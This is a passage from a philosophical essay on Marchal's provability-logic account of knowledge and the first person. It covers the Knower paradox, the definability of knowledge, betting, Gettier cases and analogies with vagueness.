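The traveller's uncertainty about the two cities led Marchal to variants of the knower. If the traveller is certain of p, he shouldn't also be certain of ¬p. Provability doesn't guarantee this, because an inconsistent agent proves both. In the trees used for GL, the trouble arises at the topmost points, where □p is true for every p. Marchal calls them dead ends, and he excludes them by adding the condition that the agent does not refute p:

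- The agent bets on p when □p ∧ ¬□¬p.
- The agent bets correctly on p when □p ∧ ¬□¬p ∧ p.

Marchal speaks of betting because the added condition holds only if the agent is consistent, which the agent must assume without proof. Likewise, a traveller who steps into the teleporter can't prove that he will survive. Marchal also argues that the laws of physics follow from the logic of such bets, but the definability result doesn't depend on this claim.

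A sound agent believes, knows, bets on and bets correctly on exactly the same sentences. The agent can't prove this, and it can prove different things about each of the four notions.

| Notion | Condition on p | Does the agent prove that it implies p? | Does the agent prove it whenever it proves p? | Can a sound agent define it by one formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believing | □p | No | Yes | Yes |
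| Knowing | □p ∧ p | Yes | Yes | No |
| Betting | □p ∧ ¬□¬p | No | No | Yes |
| Betting correctly | □p ∧ ¬□¬p ∧ p | Yes | No | No |

An agent can bet on a false statement. If PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction" does so, because it proves this false axiom and does not refute it. A consistent agent can never prove that it is betting on anything, even a tautology, because proving ¬□¬p for any p would prove its own consistency.

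The agent can still define betting. The code of ¬p can be calculated from the code of p, so "x is provable and the negation of x is not" is a formula with one variable. Marchal calls the notion "clearly arithmetisable". The diagonal lemma then yields a sentence k equivalent to "I do not bet on k". Marchal gives its solution as □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, which the trees confirm:

1. At a topmost point, □k and □¬k are both true. The agent does not bet on k there, so k is true.
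2. At a point with only topmost points above it, □k is true and □¬k is false. The agent bets on k, so k is false.
3. At any lower point, k is true at some points above and false at others. So □k is false, the agent does not bet on k, and k is true.

So k is false only where the agent is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The sentence is true of every sound agent, and no contradiction follows.

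Correct betting contains p outside the box, as knowing does. The Knower paradox does not settle its case directly, because the agent can prove p without proving that it bets correctly on p. A similar argument does settle it. Suppose that some formula O(x) defined correct betting, and let n be a sentence for which the agent proves n ↔ ¬O(n), writing O(n) for O applied to the code of n. The agent then proves each of these lines:

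1. n. If n were false, O(n) would hold, and correct bets are true.
2. □n. The agent has proved line 1.
3. □¬n. By line 1, O(n) is false. Since n and □n hold, the condition that fails must be ¬□¬n.
4. □⊥. This follows from lines 2 and 3.

A sound agent does not prove that it is inconsistent, so it has no such formula.

Marchal also offers betting as a way to define the first person, although he wonders in brackets whether it is a first person plural. If betting is a first-person notion of either kind, then a machine can define a first-person notion, which makes it hard to treat undefinability as the distinguishing feature of the first person. The notions a machine cannot define are those that include the truth of p.

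### Is true belief knowledge?

In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates rejects the definition of knowledge as true opinion because a skilled advocate can persuade jurors to reach the correct verdict about a robbery that only an eyewitness could know about. The jurors then have a true opinion without knowledge. This objection has limited force against K because the agent proves its beliefs instead of taking them from an advocate. That is closer to Theaetetus's later suggestion of true opinion with an account, though Socrates finds fault with that as well.

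In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers "Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck.

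An unsound agent can be in the same position. Take PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction", and consider this sentence:

PA proves a contradiction, or PA together with the axiom "PA proves no contradiction" is consistent.

The agent proves the sentence because it accepts the first half as an axiom. If PA is sound, that half is false, but the second half is true, so the whole sentence is true. The agent therefore knows it, by the definition of K. But all of the agent's proofs of the sentence rely on the false axiom. PA alone can't prove the sentence. If it could, PA with the axiom "PA proves no contradiction" would prove its own consistency.

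Such cases can't arise for a sound agent, because its proofs never rely on a falsehood. Marchal considers only machines that are at least correct about themselves, and he usually has sound ones in mind, so Gettier's objection does little to weaken his main argument. But it does show that K doesn't define knowledge for agents in general.

Marchal replies that philosophers who reject true belief as knowledge are claiming, openly or not, that they can tell waking from dreaming. On his hypothesis nobody can, because an accurate enough simulation would feel the same. His example is Norman Malcolm, who argued against consciousness both in dreams and in machines.

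The reply succeeds against someone who demands that a knower always be able to tell that he knows, but Socrates and Gettier don't demand this. The eyewitness differs from the juror in how she came by her belief, though she may be no better than he is at proving that she isn't dreaming.

Marchal says the idea came from noticing that someone who is awake can never be sure of it, while a dreamer sometimes realises that he is dreaming. He tentatively reads ¬□⊥ as "I am awake", which gives provability a similar asymmetry. A consistent agent can't prove that it is consistent, whereas an inconsistent one proves that it is inconsistent. But an inconsistent agent also proves that it is consistent, so the dreamer in this model is equally convinced that he is awake.

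### Whose knowledge is it?

Even if K defined knowledge perfectly, it might not define the first person. Nothing in □p ∧ p corresponds to "I", and we can write the same formula with a description of any other theory in place of Bew.

For example, PA can express what the usual axioms of set theory prove about numbers. Let Zp mean that set theory proves p and p is true, written as a sentence of arithmetic in the same way as Kp. PA proves Zp → p by logic alone. Whenever PA proves p, set theory also proves p, and PA can prove that it does, so PA proves Zp. The Knower argument needs only these two facts, so PA can't define the knowledge of set theory, for the same reason that it can't define its own.

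The result is different for a weaker agent that has only finitely many of PA's axioms. For each sentence p, PA can prove "if this agent proves p, then p". The added conjunct p is therefore redundant, and the agent's provability formula also defines its knowledge. So whether PA can define an agent's knowledge depends on how much PA can prove about the agent's reliability, not on whether the agent is PA itself.

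Feferman's two descriptions of PA raise a further problem. If K*p is □*p ∧ p, where □* allows only approved axioms, then K* and K apply to the same sentences, provided PA is consistent. PA proves ¬□*⊥, and it also proves that the finitely many axioms used in that proof are approved. It therefore proves K*(¬□*⊥), which we could read as "I know that I am consistent". For K, it proves the opposite, ¬K(¬□⊥). Adding "and p" to each description doesn't help the agent decide which one describes it.

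Marchal could answer that the knower resembles "I" because no description can replace it, just as no description of himself could replace "I" for Perry's shopper. The resemblance is real, but no formula of arithmetic can replace "is true" either, and nobody concludes that truth is a self. "I" is also easy to use. Perry had no trouble referring to himself once he had noticed the torn sack, whereas the agent's language has no name for the knower.

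Marchal describes believing, knowing and betting as different points of view on the same machine. This explains how one set of sentences can obey several logics. But anyone who has the machine's description can take all of these points of view, and can write □p ∧ p about the machine as easily as the machine can. The phrase "point of view" suggests a subject who occupies it, but the formula contains no such subject. By the test drawn from Perry and Lewis, K is a third-person description of an agent's true beliefs.

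### Review and reception

The mathematics of K is well established and does not depend on Marchal. In another message, *Re: Observer Moment = Sigma1-Sentences*, he refers readers to a full chapter on it in George Boolos's 1993 textbook. In 1990 Sergei Artemov proposed that □p ∧ p is what mathematicians mean by informal provability. His proposal supports K as an account of proof but does not involve the first person.

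Marchal himself proposed identifying the knower with the first person. By his account in the book, the University of Brussels judged his 750-page thesis unacceptable in 1995 without hearing him, in a one-page report that found no errors but no original results either. He defended a thesis at the University of Lille on 2 June 1998 and received a research prize from the newspaper *Le Monde* that year. A seminar announcement from IRIDIA (2013), the Brussels institute where he worked, lists the thesis as published in 2010. He also published a six-page chapter, *Comment on Brian D. Josephson's "Biological Observer-Participation and Wheeler's 'Law Without Law'"*, in a Springer collection (Marchal, 2012). In the abstract of a later work, he still uses the variants of provability to give each machine a knower and an observer.

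Other writers have been more interested in the teleporter and in physics. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) discusses first-person indeterminacy and Marchal's universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program a little at a time, as part of his case that the physical world is not fundamental. That case starts from the diary, and its informal steps do not use the definition of K. Marchal reports that many people have checked his argument about physics, but he writes that he is "less sure" of his choice of the *Theaetetus* definitions and that others are possible.

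## What can be defined from inside and what from outside

Marchal's claim that the knower cannot name itself rests on the theorem that a consistent agent has no formula K(x) for which it proves K(code of p) ↔ (□p ∧ p) for every sentence p. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence n that the agent proves equivalent to ¬(□n ∧ n). By the Knower argument, no consistent agent can prove such an equivalence for any sentence.

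*A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test* (2014) describes the Knower paradox as the "Arithmetic Undefinability of Knowledge", by analogy with Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. The result is weaker than Tarski's because it concerns only what the agent can prove, and only definitions that cover all sentences at once. If we relax either condition, a definition becomes possible.

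### What the provability formula picks out

A sound agent knows exactly the sentences it proves, so Bew(x) already picks out what it knows. For this purpose, it matters only which sentences the formula is true of. *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (2022) gives the condition for provability predicates: the formula must be true of a sentence's code if and only if the theory proves the sentence. This can hold without the agent proving anything about its own soundness, which is why □p ↔ Kp belongs to GLS but not to GL.

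No arithmetical formula is true of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic, regardless of which agent does the proving. A sound agent's knowledge does have a definition in arithmetic, but the agent cannot verify it.

Arithmetic can define an agent's knowledge from outside if and only if the agent is sound. To see why soundness is necessary, suppose an agent proves some false sentence f. For any sentence q, it also proves "f or q", which is true exactly when q is. By the definition of K, the agent therefore knows "f or q" exactly when q is true. Smith's inference about Jones's Ford and Barcelona has the same form. If some arithmetical formula picked out what this agent knows, we could define truth by applying that formula to the code of "f or q", which Tarski's theorem rules out.

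The agent can verify part of the definition. By Löb's theorem, it can confirm that Bew is correct for a given sentence if and only if that sentence is one of its own theorems. There are other formulas whose correctness it can confirm for more sentences.

### Knowledge by degrees

Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. To find a sentence's level of complexity, logicians move the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number" to the front and count the blocks they form, starting a new block whenever "for every" changes to "there is" or the reverse. Phrases with a limit, such as "for every number below 100", do not count, because a machine can check the cases one by one.

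- "2430 is even" has level 0.
- "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has level 1. So does ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥.
- "For every number there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime" has level 2.

A machine can calculate whether a sentence of level 0 is true, and arithmetic has a formula for every such calculation. A level 1 sentence "for every y, A(y)" is true if the calculation for A(m) returns "true" for every number m. We can write this condition as a formula by putting "for every m" in front of the formula for level 0. Each further level needs another quantifier in front. Since a formula has only finitely many quantifiers, this method never produces a single formula that works for all levels.

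Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, uses a series of such truth definitions. Let Trueₙ(x) be the one for sentences up to level n. For each such sentence p, PA proves Trueₙ(p) ↔ p. The agent can therefore define a knower for each level:

Kₙ(x): Bew(x) and Trueₙ(x).

For every p up to level n, the agent proves Kₙ(p) ↔ (□p ∧ p). Because Kₙ has a variable for codes, the agent can also generalise about what it knows. For example, it can express "something that I know, of level 2 or below, mentions the number 7", although it could not use □p ∧ p to express "something that I know mentions the number 7".

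At level 1, let p be a sentence of the form "there is a y such that A(y)", where a machine can check A. If p is true, some number passes the check, and the check amounts to a proof of p. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it proves p → □p for all such sentences. Marchal takes this as the mark of a machine that knows it is universal, meaning able to carry out any computation. The agent can therefore prove that □p ∧ p is equivalent to p, so that it knows every true sentence of this form, though it still can't prove that everything it proves is true.

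Now apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Kₙ(x). This gives a sentence d for which the agent proves d ↔ ¬Kₙ(d), or "I do not know this sentence at level n". If d had level n or below, the agent would prove Kₙ(d) ↔ (□d ∧ d), and the contradiction of the Knower paradox would return. So a consistent agent's d must have a higher level. What happens next depends on this:

1. The agent can find out the level of d by inspecting its quantifiers.
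2. Trueₙ applies only to sentences up to level n, so the agent proves ¬Trueₙ(d), and therefore ¬Kₙ(d).
3. By the equivalence, it proves d.
4. Having proved d, it also proves □d ∧ d.

The agent knows d, but Kₙ does not cover it. There is no paradox, because Kₙ is not meant to cover sentences like d. Defining truth for level n takes one more block of quantifiers than the sentences of level n have, so d has level n + 1, and Kₙ₊₁ covers it.

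Restricting the class of sentences does not avoid this. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that for sentences with n quantifier blocks, the first of which is "for every", the truth definition can have the same form as the sentences it covers. But the diagonal sentence contains the negation of that definition, and negating "for every y, A(y)" gives "there is a y such that not A(y)". The diagonal sentence therefore begins with "there is" and falls outside the class.

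### What PA can prove about weaker agents

A definition from outside needs someone to establish that it is correct. Suppose one agent observes another, and let □ be the observed agent's provability formula. If the observer proves □p → p for every p, it can use □ to define what the observed agent knows.

PA can do this for any agent F that has only finitely many of PA's axioms. It proves "if F proves p, then p" as follows:

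1. Suppose F has a proof of p. Logicians know how to rewrite any such proof without detours, so that every line consists of parts of p and of F's axioms. PA can prove that this rewriting always works.
2. Since F has finitely many axioms, there is a level n that no line of the rewritten proof exceeds.
3. PA proves each of F's axioms, so it also proves that Trueₙ holds of each.
4. The rules of inference lead from truths to truths. By induction on the length of the proof, Trueₙ holds of every line.
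5. The last line is p, so Trueₙ(p) holds, and therefore p.

If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem to apply, it can't use this argument about itself. The difficulty is in proving that all its theorems are true, rather than just its axioms. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) studies theories about numbers and sets of numbers, and observes that any sufficiently strong theory of this kind with finitely many axioms can prove its own axioms true. The proof joins the axioms into one sentence and uses a truth definition for the level of that sentence. Such a theory lacks enough induction to extend this result to all its theorems. PA, by contrast, has induction for every formula, including Trueₙ for every n.

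The laws of provability are the same despite this difference in strength, provided F has a modest amount of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL does not distinguish theories with finitely many axioms from other theories.

The additional assumption an observer needs may have nothing to do with proofs or agents. Let F be the part of PA that allows induction only up to a certain level. *A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2015) starts from the statement that a certain very fast-growing function has a value for every input, and derives that F is reliable for sentences of the form "there is a y such that A(y)", where A is checkable.

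PA cannot apply the five steps to itself because its axioms have no highest level, so step 2 fails. It can still handle its proofs one at a time, since any single proof contains finitely many sentences and so has a highest level. Given a derivation in PA, Artemov's procedure finds a level n that covers all its lines, shows that Trueₙ holds of each line, and concludes that ⊥ is not among them. PA can prove that, for every number d, this procedure yields a PA proof of "d does not code a proof of ⊥".

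Artemov argues that PA thereby proves its own consistency. He thinks the usual formula ¬□⊥ states consistency poorly, because in some models of PA "every number" includes infinite numbers, which cannot code real proofs. But an agent that has proved "for every d, I can prove that d does not code a proof of ⊥" can conclude that no d codes a proof of ⊥ only if it assumes that what it can prove is true, and the original question was whether it can rely on its proofs in this way. His result also doesn't supply the missing formula K(x), which would have to cover all the agent's proofs together.

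Even this case-by-case method depends on the strength of the theories involved. Artemov reports that Sinclaire and Kurahashi independently proved that PA cannot establish the corresponding result for PA with the added axiom "PA proves no contradiction".

### Stronger agents and copies

To prove □p ↔ Kp for PA and every p, an observer needs all sentences of the form □p → p, which *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* calls "local reflection". Adding these sentences to PA as axioms gives such an observer.

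Any observer of this kind must be stronger than PA:

1. Suppose PA proves p. The observer can check the proof, so it proves □p, and by reflection it proves p. It therefore proves everything PA proves.
2. The observer proves □⊥ → ⊥, which means that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, PA does not prove this.

Only basic arithmetic is needed in the first step, so it makes no difference which axioms the observer started from.

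But not every stronger agent qualifies. PA with the added axiom "PA proves no contradiction" does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥. A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, so the axiom doesn't rule out that PA proves the false sentence □⊥. This agent does prove □p → p whenever p has the form "for every y, A(y)" and a machine can check A for each y. If such a p were false, some number would fail the check, and PA would prove that it fails. If PA also proved p, it would be inconsistent, contrary to the added axiom.

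Stronger versions of consistency extend this to higher levels. *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (2018) notes that one of them, n-consistency, is equivalent to a form of reflection for sentences with n blocks of quantifiers, the first of which is "there is". Logicians use such principles to measure strength. In *Reflection principles and provability algebras in formal arithmetic*, Beklemishev (2005) uses them to compare and classify arithmetical theories.

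Adding reflection to PA still gives the equivalences only one sentence at a time. An observer needs a formula or symbol for arithmetical truth to state in a single sentence that everything PA proves is true. Set theory has such a formula. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) instead adds symbols for both knowledge and truth to the language of arithmetic, so that "whatever is known is true" can be a single axiom.

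| Observer of PA | Sentences p for which it proves □p ↔ Kp |
|---|---|
| PA itself, or a copy of PA | Only those that PA proves |
| PA with "PA proves no contradiction" | At least those that PA proves and those of the form "for every y, A(y)" with A checkable |
| PA with □p → p for every p | All, one at a time |
| Set theory | All, in a single statement |

The copy in the first row is a second machine that proves the same theorems as PA. It describes the first machine from outside, so its statements about that machine's proofs aren't about itself. But since it proves only what PA proves, it can't prove □p → p for every p, and by Löb's theorem it fails for exactly the same sentences as the original.

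Two consistent agents also cannot prove each other's reliability if each can carry out the argument of the second incompleteness theorem. If A proved reflection for B and B proved it for A, then A would prove that B is consistent. B would prove this too, because reflection for A lets B prove everything A proves. But by Gödel's theorem, B cannot prove its own consistency.

The copy can prove that the original is consistent if it describes the original in another way. Rosser's method suggests the formula "x has a proof, and no proof with a smaller code refutes x". If PA is consistent, this formula is true of exactly the sentences that PA proves. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that, for one formula of Rosser's type, the laws that the theory can prove form the modal logic KD. This logic lacks Löb's principle and contains ¬□⊥, which expresses the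 original's consistency under this description.

The copy still can't prove that everything the original proves is true. Whenever PA proves a sentence, the copy can confirm by a finite check that Rosser's formula holds of that sentence. If the copy also proved "if Rosser's formula holds of p, then p" for every p, it would have both premises of the Knower paradox: factivity and the rule "if proved, then known". The same argument applies to Feferman's formula Bew*, which allows only approved axioms.

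De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, describe a sequence of observers that C. Anthony Anderson built into a theory of knowledge. His first knowledge predicate covers what PA without induction proves. He then adds the axioms "if p is known in the first sense, then p" to that theory, and his second predicate covers what the enlarged theory proves. Repeating this step gives a predicate for every level. These levels track the strength of the proving theory, whereas the levels of Kₙ track the complexity of the sentences known. The principle that knowledge at one level is true is known only at the next level up. *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* accepts that the paradox gives a reason to distinguish levels of knowledge, but denies that it justifies a uniform hierarchy like Anderson's.

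The copy shows that an agent can differ from PA and still be unable to define what PA knows. PA can likewise be unable to define what a different agent knows. One example is an agent whose axioms are finitely many of PA's axioms and the further axiom that those lead to a contradiction. PA proves that the further axiom is false, but it still can't define what the agent knows. If it could, it could also define truth, by the argument about "f or q".

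What can be defined depends on whether the observer can prove that the agent is reliable. If the agent contains PA, only a stronger theory can prove this, so being separate from the agent is not enough.

### What a defender of the first-person reading can answer

Marchal acknowledges that Bew and K pick out the same sentences, and calls the two notions "ontic-equivalent" but "epistemic-non-equivalent". A defender can say that the first person concerns how things stand for the agent, so a coincidence visible only from outside is irrelevant. The two notions also obey different logics, GL for believing and S4Grz for knowing.

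But Rosser's formula and Bew also obey different logics and are true of the same sentences, if PA is consistent, and nobody takes either to be a first-person notion. And if a notion were first-person for an observer whenever the observer couldn't prove the equivalence, the original's knower would be first-person for the copy too, because the copy can't prove the equivalence either.

Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, gives the defender better material. He imagines a mathematician, Peter, whose proofs include any demonstration that does not rest on experience. Peter recognises that whatever he proves is true, and concludes that he can't prove 0 = 1. Suppose a formal theory S proves exactly what Peter can prove. If S is consistent, it can't prove the formula meant to express Peter's conclusion. Horsten infers that the provability formula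 of S does not fully express "Peter is able to prove", even if it is true of exactly the sentences he can prove. The defender can add that the formula leaves out Peter's trust in his own proofs.

However, this trust comes from the concept of proof, so anyone who has the concept can share it. Horsten treats "if Peter proves it, it is true" as a conceptual truth about proof, and quotes the logician William Reinhardt's remark that we would not call something knowledge if it were not true. Horsten also suggests that Peter may know which sentences he uses as axioms without knowing that they are all true. In that case Peter is like an agent that proves ¬K⊥, "I do not know a contradiction", but not ¬□⊥. He can be certain that he has no proof of 0 = 1, in the sense of "proof" that requires truth, and still be unsure about his axioms.

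The philosopher Paul Benacerraf distinguished the claim that Peter can prove which machine he is from the claim that Peter can prove he is some machine without knowing which. Reinhardt showed that the first claim leads to a contradiction, given standard assumptions about proof and truth. If Peter could prove that a certain machine lists exactly the sentences he can prove, he could also prove that the machine never lists 0 = 1, and the machine would then be a consistent theory that proves its own consistency. Reinhardt conjectured that the second claim is consistent, and Timothy Carlson later confirmed this. An outsider might well know which machine Peter is, so this looks like a real difference between self and other.

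An outsider who is no stronger than Peter can't identify him with a machine either. Suppose a colleague can prove the same sentences of arithmetic as Peter and also accepts that whatever Peter proves is true. If she could prove that a certain machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences Peter can prove, she could prove that it never lists 0 = 1. Peter could then prove this too, so the machine would list it, and the contradiction would return.

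As the defender can still point out, no consistent agent can prove its own reliability, though it can sometimes prove another agent's. But by Löb's theorem, it fails in its own case for the same reason it fails for a copy of itself, because proving that an agent such as PA is reliable takes a stronger theory, and no theory is stronger than itself. This difference doesn't make reliability a first-person notion, any more than height is one because nobody is taller than himself.

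## Why the notion may seem vague to the agent

The agent's failure to define what it knows might explain why the notion seems vague to it, even if that failure has nothing to do with selfhood. In a message to an online discussion group, Marchal (2016) describes consciousness as a more focused kind of knowledge, which he writes as □p ∧ ¬□⊥ ∧ p. This is equivalent to correct betting, because an agent that proves p refutes p exactly when it is inconsistent. No machine can define the notion for itself, and Marchal says this explains why consciousness and qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red) seem "so elusive" to machines that try to define them.

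"Elusive" could mean at least four things:

- The notion has no definition. The agent's language contains no single formula for it.
- The notion has borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has them. A man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and neither measuring him nor thinking about the word will decide the matter.
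- The notion has a sharp boundary, but the agent cannot find out where it lies.
- The agent cannot put the notion into words, as people often say of the smell of coffee.

Marchal's theorem shows only that there is no definition, which does not settle whether there are borderline cases. A word can have a definition and still be vague. For example, "child" in one sense means "immature offspring", and it is vague because "immature" is. A notion can also lack a definition without being vague. Arithmetical truth has no definition in arithmetic, but on the usual view every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false, so there are no borderline cases.

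Marchal also calls sensations "incommunicable" knowledge, and in 2001 called a machine's consistency "ineffable". The agent can state its consistency, as ¬□⊥, but can't prove it, and Marchal uses "ineffable" to mean "true but unprovable". In 1999 Marchal suggested that truths of this kind about what a machine observes could provide a logic of qualia. Being ineffable in this sense is independent of being undefinable. The plain knower K is undefinable but not ineffable, since the agent can prove every law of K that is true of it. Betting is ineffable, because "I bet on 0 = 0" is true of a sound agent that cannot prove it, yet the agent can define betting with a single formula.

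### Which cases the agent can settle

We can test whether K has anything like borderline cases by checking what a sound agent can prove about its knowledge of each of four sentences. The example is new but uses only the laws of provability given earlier.

- 0 = 0. The agent proves this, so it also proves K(0 = 0).
- 0 = 1. The agent refutes this, and K(0 = 1) implies it, so the agent proves ¬K(0 = 1).
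- ¬□⊥, "I am consistent". We saw earlier that the agent proves ¬K(¬□⊥).
- □⊥, "I am inconsistent". K(□⊥) is equivalent to □⊥, which a sound agent neither proves nor refutes. So it proves neither K(□⊥) nor ¬K(□⊥).

From outside, every case has an answer. The agent knows that 0 = 0 and knows none of the other three sentences. But the last case is unsettled for the agent, meaning that the agent can prove neither answer. It can't prove that the case is unsettled, because that would require proving a sentence of the form ¬□p, which no consistent agent can do. It can prove only that the case is unsettled if and only if it does not prove its own inconsistency.

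The lack of a definition may seem to explain the unsettled case. To test this explanation, the table lists the answers to the same question for the other notions from Marchal's list. The agent bets on p if it proves p and does not refute it, and it bets correctly if p is also true. "Yes" means that the agent proves that the notion applies to the sentence, and "no" means that it proves that the notion does not apply.

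| Sentence | Believing (definable) | Knowing (not definable) | Betting (definable) | Betting correctly (not definable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| 0 = 1 | Unsettled | No | No | No |
| "I am consistent" | Unsettled | No | No | No |
| "I am inconsistent" | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |

If we add "and p is true" to believing or betting, the agent can no longer define the notion, but fewer cases are left unsettled. For every sentence p, if a sound agent could settle the case without the added condition, it can still settle it with the condition. For belief, if the agent proves □p, it also proves p and therefore Kp, and it never proves ¬□p. For betting, the agent never proves that it bets on anything, and whenever it proves that it does not bet on p, it also proves that it does not bet correctly on p.

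The unsettled cases arise because the agent can't rule out that it is inconsistent and proves everything, not because of undefinability. Correct betting, the notion Marchal was writing about, might deserve the word "elusive", since the agent can't prove that it bets correctly on even one sentence. But the agent can define betting, and it can't prove that it bets on even one sentence either.

### A sharp line that the agent cannot find

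Philosophers called epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, but nobody can know what it is. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, as holding that our language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation.

Wright (1995) says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that an epistemicist has to make it credible that sharp boundaries exist and explain why we cannot locate them. Both are hard to do for heaps but easy for K. K has a sharp boundary because a sound agent knows exactly the sentences it proves, and every sentence either has a proof or doesn't. The second incompleteness theorem explains why the agent can't always tell which.

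Wright adds that we have no clear idea what it would mean to locate the boundary of an ordinary vague word. We do have a clear idea for K, because a stronger theory can settle cases that the agent can't. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA proves no contradiction" proves that PA does not know □⊥.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which only some methods of inquiry can settle, from absolute ones, which none can. For example, detectives sometimes could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. K(□⊥) is also a relative borderline case, because PA cannot settle it but some others can.

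Williamson's explanation of our ignorance does not carry over to K. He thinks knowledge requires a margin for error. I can know that a pile is a heap only if the piles I can't tell apart from it are also heaps, and near the boundary some of them are not. But a proof needs no such margin. The agent knows that 0 = 0, however closely that sentence resembles the false sentence 0 = 1.

Williamson also rejects the principle that whoever knows p knows that they know it, but this principle holds for K. The corresponding principle for vagueness is that whatever is clear is clearly clear. *Modelling higher-order vagueness* calls it controversial, while *If It's Clear, Then It's Clear That It's Clear, or is It?* argues that epistemicists can accept it without contradiction. So K fits the idea of a hidden sharp line, but not Williamson's account of why the line is hidden.

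The closest match is the theory in Bobzien's *A Generic Solution to the Sorites Paradox* (2024), which uses the box to mean "one can tell that". A case is borderline if one can't tell whether the word applies to it. Her logic, S4M, adds an axiom to S4 that implies one can never tell that a borderline case is borderline. Bobzien herself compares S4M with S4Grz, which contains everything in S4M and is the logic of what is both true and provable in PA.

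Bobzien's comparison relies on the fact that if a sentence is a theorem, a search will eventually find a proof and stop. If it isn't, the search may go on forever without showing that no proof exists. She imagines competent speakers in the same position. They answer when they can tell whether something is blue, but they keep reconsidering a borderline case without ever being able to tell that it is borderline.

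The agent's knowledge has the same structure. Call a sentence p open if the agent knows neither p nor ¬p. The agent can prove that if any sentence is open, it is consistent, because an inconsistent agent proves both p and ¬p and so knows whichever is true. The agent can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose I know that p is open. Then I have a proof that p is open.
2. I can turn that proof into a proof that I am consistent.
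3. By the second incompleteness theorem, I am therefore inconsistent.
4. So p is not open. But whatever I know is true, so p is open, which is a contradiction.

The agent therefore proves, for every p, "I do not know that p is open". *Higher-order Vagueness, Radical Unclarity, and Absolute Agnosticism* similarly defends an account of vagueness on which there are no clear borderline cases.

Bobzien also holds that if a word has borderline cases, one can't tell whether it has any. The agent is again in a similar position. By Rosser's theorem, "there is a sentence that I neither prove nor refute" is equivalent to "I am consistent", so a consistent agent cannot prove it.

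However, K corresponds to "one can tell that" in this comparison, not to "blue" or "heap". Bobzien and Rumfitt likewise use S4M as the logic of "it is clearly the case that". The shared laws show that the agent's knowledge behaves like the ability to tell, as one would expect of knowledge, but not that "what I know" is a vague notion.

### Small steps without a paradox

Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a one-day-old human being is a child, and if an n-day-old human being is a child, then so is one who is n + 1 days old. It follows that a 36,500-day-old is a child. The paradox needs both a gradual series from a clear case to a clear non-case and a principle of tolerance, which is the claim that one small step never makes the difference.

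The four sentences in the table do not form a series, but we can construct one, which is also a new example. Let C(n) be the sentence "no number up to n codes a proof of ⊥". A single formula of the agent's language can express "I know C(n)" for all n, because C(n) is simple enough for a machine to check, as with the knowers of bounded complexity.

1. For each particular number, the agent can check that C(n) is true. It therefore proves "I know C(0)", "I know C(1)", and so on.
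2. It also proves every conditional of the form "if I know C(n), then I know C(n + 1)", because it proves the second half.
3. Suppose it also proved the general statement "for every n, if I know C(n), then I know C(n + 1)". By induction, it would prove that it knows C(n) for every n.
4. Since whatever it knows is true, it would then have proved that no number codes a proof of ⊥, which means that it is consistent.

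A consistent agent accepts each step but can't prove the general premise. It can't prove that the series has no sharp line, meaning a last number n for which it knows C(n). From outside, we can see that there is no such line, because the agent knows C(n) for every n.

This is not a sorites paradox, because both the premise and the conclusion are true. The series has no clear non-case at the far end, such as the hundred-year-old in a sorites about who counts as a child. The agent accepts the step from n to n + 1 because it has checked that n + 1 does not code a proof of ⊥, not because the step is too small to matter, as it would matter if n + 1 did code such a proof.

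### Truth as a vague notion

Alternatively, K may inherit vagueness from truth, since K is undefinable only because it includes the truth of p. Oms Sardans discusses two philosophers who connect truth with vagueness, Vann McGee and Hartry Field. McGee treats "true" as a vague word. The rules for using it settle whether most sentences are true but leave some undecided, including the Liar, much as the rules for "heap" leave it undecided whether some piles are heaps.

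Field restricts the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", for both the Liar and borderline cases, but for different reasons. The Liar leads to a contradiction if we accept both the law and True(p) ↔ p for every p. Vague words don't lead to a contradiction, but it seems wrong to insist that there is a fact about whether a borderline pile is a heap.

These approaches suit an agent whose language contains a predicate Know(x) and therefore a sentence n equivalent to ¬Know(n). McGee could block the Knower paradox by treating n as a borderline case of what is known, and Field could block it by refusing to assert that the agent either knows n or does not.

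But no such sentence arises for K, which applies to one arithmetical sentence at a time. The agent also reasons classically, so it proves K(□⊥) ∨ ¬K(□⊥), "either I know that I am inconsistent or I do not". Anyone who thought the case vague in Field's sense would not assert this. The agent therefore treats the question of whether K(□⊥) holds as having an answer, although it can prove neither K(□⊥) nor its negation.

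### From "cannot define" to "seems vague"

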